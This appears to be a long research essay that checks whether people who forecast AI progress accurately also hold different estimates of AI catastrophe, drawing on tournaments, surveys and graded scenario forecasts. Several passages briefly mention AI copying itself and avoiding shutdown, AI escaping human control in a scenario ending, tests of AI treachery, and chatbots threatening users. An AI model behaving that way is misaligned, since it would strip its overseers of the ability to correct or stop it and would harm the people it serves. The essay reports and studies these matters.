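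Two effects may also have cancelled out. Forecasters who generally think disasters unlikely would have gained points when no bioweapon attack or nuclear strike occurred, and would have given low estimates of extinction. Those who expected AI to advance fast would have gained points on the AI benchmark questions, and may have given high estimates of extinction from AI. Combining all the questions into one score would hide both relationships.

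For AI in particular, the group averages suggest a relationship between short-run accuracy and extinction estimates. The domain experts predicted all four benchmark results more accurately than the superforecasters did, and their median estimate of extinction from AI was eight times as high. But this compares only two groups, which also differed in recruitment, profession and dropout rate. Comparing individual experts with one another would be more convincing, since they all had specialist knowledge, but 29 people are too few to reveal anything except a fairly strong correlation.

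The tournament also had few weak forecasters, since nearly all participants were experienced or knowledgeable. This narrow range of skill makes correlations smaller, but that matters less for Matthews's proposal, because people deciding whom to believe about AI are usually choosing among well-informed people too.

### Predicting other people's forecasts

In 2023, before any questions had answers, the institute found that the participants who best predicted other participants' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The institute calls this skill intersubjective accuracy, and was testing it as an early sign of who could be trusted on long-range questions. Someone who can predict what informed people believe probably understands their arguments, which could also help them forecast risk.

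A simpler explanation is that people assume others think as they do. Suppose a group's median estimate is 1%. One member believes 0.5% and guesses that the median is 0.8%, while another believes 20% and guesses 5%. The first will predict the group far better, whether the true risk is 0.1% or 30%. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI did overestimate how worried the others were, but this is weak evidence that they were wrong about AI.

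The later scores did not strengthen the case for low estimates. If people who were good at predicting others' views gave lower estimates because they were better forecasters in general, then people who did well on the 38 questions should also have tended to give lower estimates. No such tendency appeared, though one might exist that was too weak for the tournament to detect.

A reader of the institute's announcement countered that Samotsvety, Metaculus and possibly Peter Wildeford had done exceptionally well in recent forecasting contests, and that all gave higher estimates of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and that members of the same community influence one another. Samotsvety had also seriously underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark, so it had a strong overall record and a higher estimate of risk without special foresight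 about benchmarks.

### The search for a question that would settle the dispute

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI catastrophe and 11 who were sceptical. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the exercise an adversarial collaboration, meaning that opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts. The institute found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, and through the wider effective altruism community.

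Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", the short-run questions whose answers would change their estimates the most. The table gives the medians that the Forecasting Research Institute reports for each group.

| | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
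|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100: at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100: at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI exceeds human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

"Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The last row also covers a halving of the population and a severe fall in human wellbeing.

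The concerned group's estimate fell by a fifth. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after GPT-4's release. The group did not lower its estimate mainly because the sceptics persuaded it. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap between their estimates.

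One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of participants, the answer should on average narrow the gap by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The sceptics thought such a finding had about a 1% chance. According to Karger, it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. By conservation of expected evidence, the opposite result should then lower it only to about 0.09%, since 1% × 1% + 99% × 0.09% is about 0.1%. They expected to learn almost nothing because they were almost sure of the answer, but if they were wrong, they would have to raise their estimate tenfold.

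The institute also compared cruxes with an imaginary oracle that could say for certain whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe. For at least half the participants in each group, some question was at least 5–10% as informative as the oracle. Its example is a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% and finds a question with a 20% chance of good news. The good news would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and its absence would raise it to 29.7%. Such a question could change one person's mind a lot, but it wouldn't necessarily bring two opponents closer, because the groups usually cared about different questions. The concerned participants looked for progress in alignment research, while the sceptics looked for lethal technologies or AI systems actually seeking power.

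People on both sides said beforehand that progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects would do little to change their estimates of catastrophe. This is direct evidence about Matthews's proposal. They already agreed that AI would probably surpass people at most intellectual work by 2100, but they disagreed about how long it would then take to far exceed human abilities in every field, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

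The institute selected these 22 people because they disagreed, so they can't represent everyone with a view on AI. The sceptical group included few people who gave a low estimate because they thought advanced AI was impossible this century, and such people would have had more reason to change their minds. The participants may also have misjudged how they would react to future evidence. Still, they spent far longer on the question than most people who quote a probability of doom, and they found no short-run result that would resolve much of their disagreement.

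### What the 2030 questions will add

The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has, and the two groups started with equal weight, the weighting rule would give the superforecasters 10% and the experts 90%. If he hasn't, the superforecasters' weight would rise only to 52%. Because so few experts answered, neither change would be very trustworthy.

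Other questions cover US spending on computing research, the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services. These would show whether someone who foresaw better AI systems also foresaw their effects on society. Forecasting those effects is closer to forecasting catastrophe than predicting a benchmark score is, though still far from it. Some questions won't help rank the groups. For example, both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so their scores on that question will be nearly the same whatever happens.

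The institute will also be able to compare accuracy over two or three years with accuracy over five to eight. It will then know whether those who did well by 2025 stay ahead, and whether the best forecasters over the longer period are more or less worried about extinction. More resolved questions about AI should make it easier to score participants on AI separately, which would reduce the problem of having only four AI results among 38.

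Most of the adversarial collaboration's questions also resolve by 2030, including the one about AI systems that copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The institute leaves open how much people should then trust the winning side's estimate for 2100.

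## Surveys that scored forecasters with different timelines and fears

Only a few of the 2022 tournament's 38 resolved questions were about AI. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a group that publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, invited people to forecast AI's progress and effects during 2025. It also asked when they expected AI to match or exceed humans at most work (their "timelines") and how likely they thought AI was to turn out very badly. Researchers can use those answers to check whether people who expect powerful AI soon forecast better than people who expect it later.

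Most of the 421 respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that half of them expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030 and 90% by 2040. The term means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, but usually five years or less. A few were well-known forecasters, including Ajeya Cotra, who came third, and Peter Wildeford, who came 14th.

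| Question | Level when people forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
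| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents forecast benchmark results well. Some also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and across the five benchmarks an average of 81% of those ranges did. Their ranges for AI's effects on the world were less well calibrated. Only 58% of the ranges for revenue and 73% of those for public concern contained the answer. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold.

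The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards, so pooling the two groups cancelled most of the error. A respondent's score on this question also depended partly on when they answered.

The organisers also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models' abilities were. The last column gives the Brier score of the median forecast.

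| Risk area | Increase | Median probability | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category | None |

The average of the three scores is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. But the average depends on how the organisers resolved the weapons question. In May 2025 they expected to leave it unresolved because OpenAI had changed its rating system (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). In the final results they counted it as a yes, because GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the old standard by giving real help to people with only basic training. Without that question the average is a respectable 0.14.

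These ratings are more relevant to catastrophe than a mathematics score is, but they still measure what a model could do, not how anyone will use it.

### Timelines and accuracy

People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored no better on the five benchmarks than people who expected it later. Their mean score was −0.014 and their median was +0.023, compared with +0.059 and +0.088 for the others. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. The p-value for the difference in means was 0.39, so a gap at least this large would appear 39% of the time if the two groups were equally accurate.

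Although the result is not statistically significant, there could still be a real difference, but not a very large one. The p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.17 either way, so the true difference in means is probably between 0.24 in favour of the longer timelines and 0.09 in favour of the shorter ones.

People with short timelines did tend to give higher benchmark forecasts. This made their forecasts more accurate on Cybench and OSWorld, where AI beat the median forecast, but less accurate on SWE-bench Verified, where it fell short. Timelines also depend on more than benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Someone can hold that view and still expect benchmark scores to rise quickly, if they think high scores are weak evidence that AI can do real jobs.

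The comparison also leaves out most of the people whose credibility is in dispute. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and another 40% by 2040, so about four in five of the "later" group expected it in the 2030s. By most people's standards, both groups expected fast AI progress. Within this sample, those who expected AGI a few years sooner did not show better judgement about the coming year. The survey contains very little evidence about people who thought AGI was a century away.

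Binksmith and colleagues planned to compare the accuracy of people who thought AI was very risky with that of people who thought it was less risky. They published charts of the two groups' forecasts in May 2025, but Epoch AI's analysis compares accuracy only by respondents' timelines. The comparison by risk would be worth making. If 350 people answered the risk question and three quarters of them put the risk above 10%, the survey would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy of about a third of a standard deviation. That is enough to find a moderate advantage for either group, but not a small one.

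### People who chose to take part

The respondents weren't a representative sample of AI researchers or the public, so the survey can't show what either group believes. Several prominent researchers shared their own forecasts, and some of their followers probably then took the survey. This may have made the 421 respondents' answers more alike than those of people with no connection to one another.

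Comparisons within the sample are safer, but self-selection can distort them too. In a hypothetical survey, 1,000 people with short timelines and 1,000 with long ones see the invitation, and 200 in each group are careful forecasters. In the group with short timelines, 10% of the careful forecasters and 10% of the rest take part, so 20 of the 100 respondents are careful. People with long timelines are less interested, so 10% of the careful ones take part but only 2% of the rest, which gives 20 careful respondents out of 36. The group with long timelines will score better, even though timelines and skill are unrelated among the people who saw the invitation.

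The same process could have hidden an advantage for people with short timelines. The survey shows that several hundred people who feared AI could, as a group, forecast a year of benchmark progress well, which counts against the idea that such people always exaggerate what AI will do. It doesn't show that fearing AI improved their forecasts, or that forecasting benchmarks well justifies their fear.

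### A standing panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and chose its members more deliberately. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Panel members answer a new set of questions each month, and one of the institute's stated aims is to track whose predictions prove most accurate.

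*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) made 408 comparisons between types of expert and found a statistically significant difference in 32, when chance alone would produce about 20. Comparing professions is therefore unlikely to reveal much, and the large disagreements are between individuals. The paper also compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not. Neither group consistently expected more AI progress, so general forecasting skill did not lead people to expect faster or slower progress.

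The panel has already underestimated AI on at least one benchmark. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% a few weeks after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

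That miss is less dramatic than it sounds, because the section had only 15 problems. As one reader pointed out, GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. GPT-5.2's true success rate on many similar problems could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 58%. The experts were too pessimistic, but the test is too small to rank them finely, since each problem is worth almost seven percentage points.

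In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked panel members how long AI's "time horizon", a measure from the testing organisation METR, would be by the end of the year. An 80% time horizon of three hours means that AI succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. The longest when the institute asked was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

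The public's forecast was therefore already too low, and the experts' forecast allowed for a rise of only about 10% in the rest of the year. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon has kept that pace since May, it will be about 14 hours by the end of December, four times the experts' forecast. METR's much-quoted figure of 27 hours can't be used to settle the panel's question, because it is for tasks that AI completes only half the time and comes from a newer, harder set of tasks. Even Cotra's 2026 forecast for the 50% horizon looked clearly too low by early March, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

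### Superforecasters' larger revision

In 2025 and in spring 2026, LEAP members estimated AI's impact on society by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is comparable to agriculture and level 10 to the rise of humans. The table shows the average expected level among members who answered both times.

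| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved almost twice as far as the experts, which halved the gap between them. The institute never intends to resolve such a subjective question, so this shift doesn't measure accuracy. But it suggests that superforecasters thought their earlier forecasts had been too low, and it makes those forecasts a poor guide to what they believe now.

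About 15% of experts and superforecasters raised their estimate by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

### A prize problem solved early

In August and September 2025, LEAP members estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

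The table uses forecasts from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) and shows how the median expert would score if the proof counts.

| Deadline (end of year) | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Median's Brier score if the proof counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3–20% | 0.81 |
| 2030 | 20% | 10–50% | 0.64 |
| 2040 | 60% | 30–81% | 0.16 |

AI has helped to solve the mathematical problem, but the panel's question has stricter terms. It requires credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that a solution was found by AI, or by people who testify that AI helped substantially. Most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. Alpöge guided the search but credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, which should help to meet that condition.

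The Clay Mathematics Institute responded on 4 December in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute will not award the prize on the basis of a computer check alone. Mathematicians must also understand the proof, and it must gain broad acceptance. The LEAP question requires the institute only to report a solution, not to award the prize, so the organisers will have to decide whether the institute's statement is enough.

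The scores depend heavily on that decision. If the answer for 2027 is yes, an expert who said 20% gains on one who said 3% by a factor of 6.7. If the Clay institute says nothing more definite until 2029, the answer for 2027 is no. The expert who said 3% then gains by a factor of 1.2, and the median expert's Brier score is 0.01 instead of 0.81. To judge who understood AI's mathematical ability, readers should look at the proof itself as well as the official resolution.

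Forecasters' written reasons are also informative. Many who gave low probabilities thought that current AI could not produce the new concepts such a problem needs, and the Riemann proof is strong evidence against that view. Others relied on the rule that at least two years must pass between a solution's publication and the prize. They may have judged AI's ability correctly but misread the question. Many who gave high probabilities cited a statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that his company was close to solving a problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes. The Riemann proof concerned a different problem and came from a different company, so it barely supports that reason. It better supports the forecasters who relied on AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

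Superforecasters and the public gave probabilities similar to the experts', so the result gives little reason to trust one group over another. It could help show which individuals forecast better, since the most confident tenth of experts gave at least 44.5% for 2027.

### The comparison LEAP could make

After the LiveCodeBench Pro result, the Forecasting Research Institute said it was keen to identify the most accurate forecasters and see what they believe about other topics, but it appears not to have published that analysis yet. LEAP now has most of the data the analysis would need, since the institute's 2026 risk survey was one of LEAP's rounds. In that survey, besides giving figures for 2100, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050 if progress is rapid, and at 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050 if it is slow.

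Members gave separate estimates for slow and rapid progress, so the Forecasting Research Institute could test whether accurate capability forecasters see more danger in the same level of AI. Separating the effects of advanced AI from the speed of progress matters in other subjects too. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they hold different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do, rather than about how soon it will arrive.

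LEAP also includes questions about how institutions will respond to AI. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but customers already had them, so this did not count as restricting an initial release. Members' scores on such questions would help show whether skill at forecasting AI progress carries over to forecasting institutions.

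### How wording changes estimates of risk

Any study that relates forecasters' accuracy to their fear of catastrophe has to measure that fear, and small changes in wording can change the answer enormously. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public for the chance of extinction, the median answer was 5% if people answered as a percentage, but 1 in 15 million if they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. That is roughly a millionfold difference, while the 2022 tournament's two groups differed only eightfold on extinction from AI.

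When asked for a percentage, people who mean "very unlikely" may pick a familiar small number such as 1% or 5%, while showing them examples of rare accidents may pull their answers far below what they believe. Neither format is obviously right. The effect of the format would have to be far smaller among experts and superforecasters before researchers could ignore it.

If a question's format multiplied everyone's estimate by the same amount, the correlation between accuracy and fear would not change, because the same people would still be the most worried. But people probably react to the format differently, which adds noise and makes a real correlation look weaker. If random reactions to wording vary as much as people's real beliefs do on a logarithmic scale, a true correlation of 0.3 between accuracy and fear would appear as about 0.21.

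Wording can even create a correlation between forecasting skill and worry when everyone holds the same belief. Suppose everyone believes the risk is 1 in 1,000. Skilled forecasters give that answer in either format, but unskilled ones say 5% when asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million when asked for odds. Differences in how comfortable people are with small numbers would then make the best forecasters look the least worried in a survey that used percentages and the most worried in one that used odds.

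The surveys also define catastrophe differently. The AI Digest survey asked whether the impact of high-level machine intelligence would be "extremely negative for humanity in the long run", which could include a permanent dictatorship that kills nobody. LEAP asked about the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Someone could consistently answer 30% to the first question and 3% to the second, so researchers can't combine the two surveys as if they measured one belief. Descriptions of AI Digest's timeline question also differ. Binksmith and colleagues say it covers every cognitive task, while Epoch AI says it covers every task, apparently including physical ones. A person who expects excellent software by 2029 but capable robots only in 2035 could fall into either timeline group, depending on which description is used.

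LEAP asked what share of its panel would, in 2030, describe AI progress up to then as slow, moderate or rapid, but the institute first reported the answers as probabilities. Someone might think there is a 60% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 40% chance that nobody will. They could reasonably answer 60%, the average share, or 100%, the most likely share. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected its description to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid".

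Researchers could reduce these problems by asking the same people the same questions in both formats and checking whether the most worried respondents stay the most worried. They could also ask for comparisons, such as whether AI or nuclear war is more likely to kill a tenth of humanity this century. Respondents could answer without choosing between 0.1% and 1%, so if their answers were linked to forecasting accuracy, the format would be a less likely explanation.

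## The records of people who expected scaling to work

Surveys compare hundreds of people over a year or two. A few individuals have published far more detailed forecasts of AI progress, some before ChatGPT existed. Much of their thinking is based on two documents from 2020.

In January of that year Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and measured each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text. As they added computing power, the loss fell along a smooth curve:

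loss is proportional to (computing power)^−0.05

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) found that each tenfold increase in computing power cut a model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, by about 11%. Some of the paper's trends held over a ten-millionfold range, so it was reasonable to bet that they would continue. But the trends only predicted loss, and nobody knew which abilities a model would gain as its loss fell.

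In the May 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that training larger neural networks with more computing power and data is enough, or nearly enough, to produce general abilities. OpenAI had just described GPT-3, which could translate and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples, although it was trained only to predict text. Branwen argued that networks acquire these abilities because the abilities help with prediction, and that larger networks would acquire more of them. Branwen was right about the direction of AI progress over the next few years, but the essay has few dated predictions to score. Four other forecasts are specific enough to grade.

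### Bio Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors, estimated when AI would be able to transform the economy. Cotra estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such a system, using comparisons such as the computing power of a human brain. She then estimated how fast the computing power available for training was growing, and how fast better algorithms were making each operation more useful. Together, these trends determine how fast "effective" computing power grows, and so when it reaches the amount required. Her median estimate for that date was in the early 2050s.

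Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Ajeya Cotra's predicted growth rates with the actual rates from 2020 to 2025. In the table, her figure for computing power is calculated from the other two.

| Growth per year | Bio Anchors | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective computing power | 3.6× | 10.7× |

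Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how quickly chips would get cheaper. About three quarters of her error, on a logarithmic scale, came from her forecast of algorithmic progress. If the distance from GPT-3 to AGI is twelve powers of ten, covering it takes about 22 years with growth of 3.6 times a year and less than 12 years with growth of 10.7 times a year. Cotra's date was later than the 22-year figure implies, partly because she expected spending growth to slow. When the analyst John Crox put the actual growth rates into an updated version of the model, it gave a date of 2030.

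Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper about image classifiers, then lowered it because she thought progress might be slower on harder tasks than on narrow ones. In fact, algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where more is left to discover. She warned readers that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other major part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed the weakness at the time, while Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method.

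A forecaster can be right about most premises and still get the date wrong by decades. Cotra's model at least used quantities that people could measure every year, so others could find the mistake and correct it. A forecast of catastrophe also multiplies uncertain premises, but nobody has yearly data for several of them.

The growth rates are on record, but AGI hasn't arrived, so part of this grade is itself a forecast. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote one of the other three forecasts, calls the predicted date for AGI about twenty years too late because most people now expect it sooner.

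### What 2026 Looks Like

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* later said the story could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the story was published.

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) and Daniel Kokotajlo went through Kokotajlo's 2021 story about the years to 2026. Kokotajlo had expected text predictors to become chatbots, chatbots to write notes to themselves before answering, and agents to use computers and browse the web by 2025. All of that happened roughly on time. He also predicted that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about making them run for longer, in teams that check one another's work. He was less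 accurate about details. For example, he thought companies would create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they trained them on problems in coding, mathematics and web research.

His economic predictions were mixed. He correctly expected AI revenue in 2023 to cover training costs of over $100 million, and he expected no visible effect on economic growth by 2026. But he thought the chip shortage would ease in 2024, and it got worse.

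Kokotajlo's largest mistakes were political. His story describes a flood of AI propaganda, heavy AI censorship, and an internet so divided that American liberals and conservatives use different technology by 2026. He concedes that he was probably wrong about this, though he thinks it's possible that the propaganda is as bad as he predicted and nobody has noticed. Because that possibility is hard to rule out, the prediction is hard to prove wrong. He foresaw the dispute over American restrictions on selling chips to China, but put it in 2024 instead of 2022.

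One of Kokotajlo's predictions came close to the subject of catastrophe. He wrote that researchers would set up situations in which an AI could gain by treachery, get confusing results and argue about what they meant. Collier agrees that this happened often in 2025. The prediction was about researchers, so its accuracy doesn't settle whether advanced AI will be treacherous.

Kokotajlo admits that he was somewhat lucky with the exact years and that many of his predictions were too vague to score. When Collier asked how much his record should raise trust in his later work, he answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". The 2021 story needed about four technical transitions, and his later scenario needs more. If he had an 80% chance of being right about each, he would have a 41% chance of getting all four right but only a 17% chance of getting eight right.

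### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Aschenbrenner expected the computing power used in training and the efficiency of algorithms each to grow about 3.2 times a year (half a power of ten). Together those make tenfold growth a year, close to the 10.7 times that Astral Codex Ten reports. But most of the years covered by that figure came before *Situational Awareness*, so Aschenbrenner was partly fitting a trend he could already see. The analyst Nathan Delisle checked the arithmetic a year later and found the pace roughly right, although individual models varied from the trend by about a factor of three in either direction.

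Aschenbrenner was also right that investment would soar, and if anything he underestimated it. Revenue has grown more slowly than in his sketch, which had a single company earning about $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. Jamie Harris, who evaluated the report in March 2026, put the most generous figure at about $60 billion.

Aschenbrenner's clearest miss was about how AI would spread. He expected freely downloadable models to fade as American companies' secret algorithms gave them a lasting lead. By mid-2026 the best Chinese models of this kind were only about three to six months behind, and much cheaper. The very best models are still proprietary, but his case for guarding the laboratories like military sites assumed that secrecy would keep advanced AI from rivals for much longer than a few months. His prediction that the US government would start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028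 isn't due yet.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027 and quickly producing superintelligence. In one of its two endings, called "race", AI escapes human control. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. If AGI does arrive in 2027, the scenario will look right even though they thought a later date more likely than not.

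Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, though other ways of averaging give 58% to 84%. The scenario predicted that the best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

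Two other misses bear more directly on danger. The scenario gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but the authors now think the real lead was two months at most. A company with a smaller lead has less time to pause for safety. The authors also expected no more incidents in 2025 as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots threatened or insulted users without much prompting. That forecast may have been too reassuring, since they acknowledge a possible counterexample in "MechaHitler", an episode that year involving the chatbot Grok.

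In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The new estimate is not directly comparable with the first, because *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* left out older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The largest error was the prediction that the public would care more about AI. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase, and they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. A reader replied that people who work on AI are surrounded by people who talk about it, so the survey deserved more trust than the authors' impressions. The scenario also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened.

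Three months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led the team that wrote the scenario to estimate that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which they put at five months ahead of the scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

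The group's own model had not predicted this. In August, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. The result would favor a forecaster who had given it 20% over him by a factor of at least five. In the spring, his median for AI that replaces a company's human programmers had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). People who cite the group's record should specify which of its forecasts they mean.

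Outsiders also can't fully check the estimate of 1.7. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR thought AI was responsible for about 80% of a roughly twofold acceleration, which is a factor of 1.7 on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would bring AI's share below 50% and the factor below 1.4.

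### From technology to society

The table summarises the four forecasts, along with the predictions for 2025 that Cotra reviewed on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

| Forecast | Technology | Business | Politics and society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Computing power close, algorithms much too slow | Spending close | None graded |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Assistants and agents right, training method wrong | Revenue right, chip supply wrong | Chip restrictions right but dated late, propaganda and divided internet wrong |
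| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Pace about right | Investment too low, revenue too high | Wrong about how AI would spread between countries |
| Cotra, 2024 | Benchmarks somewhat too high | Revenue much too low | Public concern too high |
| *AI 2027* | Somewhat too fast in 2025 | Revenue slightly too low | Public concern too high, no Chinese national project |

Accuracy falls between the first column and the last. Business doesn't fit neatly between them, because Cotra was too cautious there. She expected the leading companies' combined revenue rate to reach about $17 billion by the end of 2025, little more than half the actual figure. Forecasts about technology haven't always been too bold either. At the start of 2026, Cotra was about 80% confident that by the end of the year AI would still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical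 computer science. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics.

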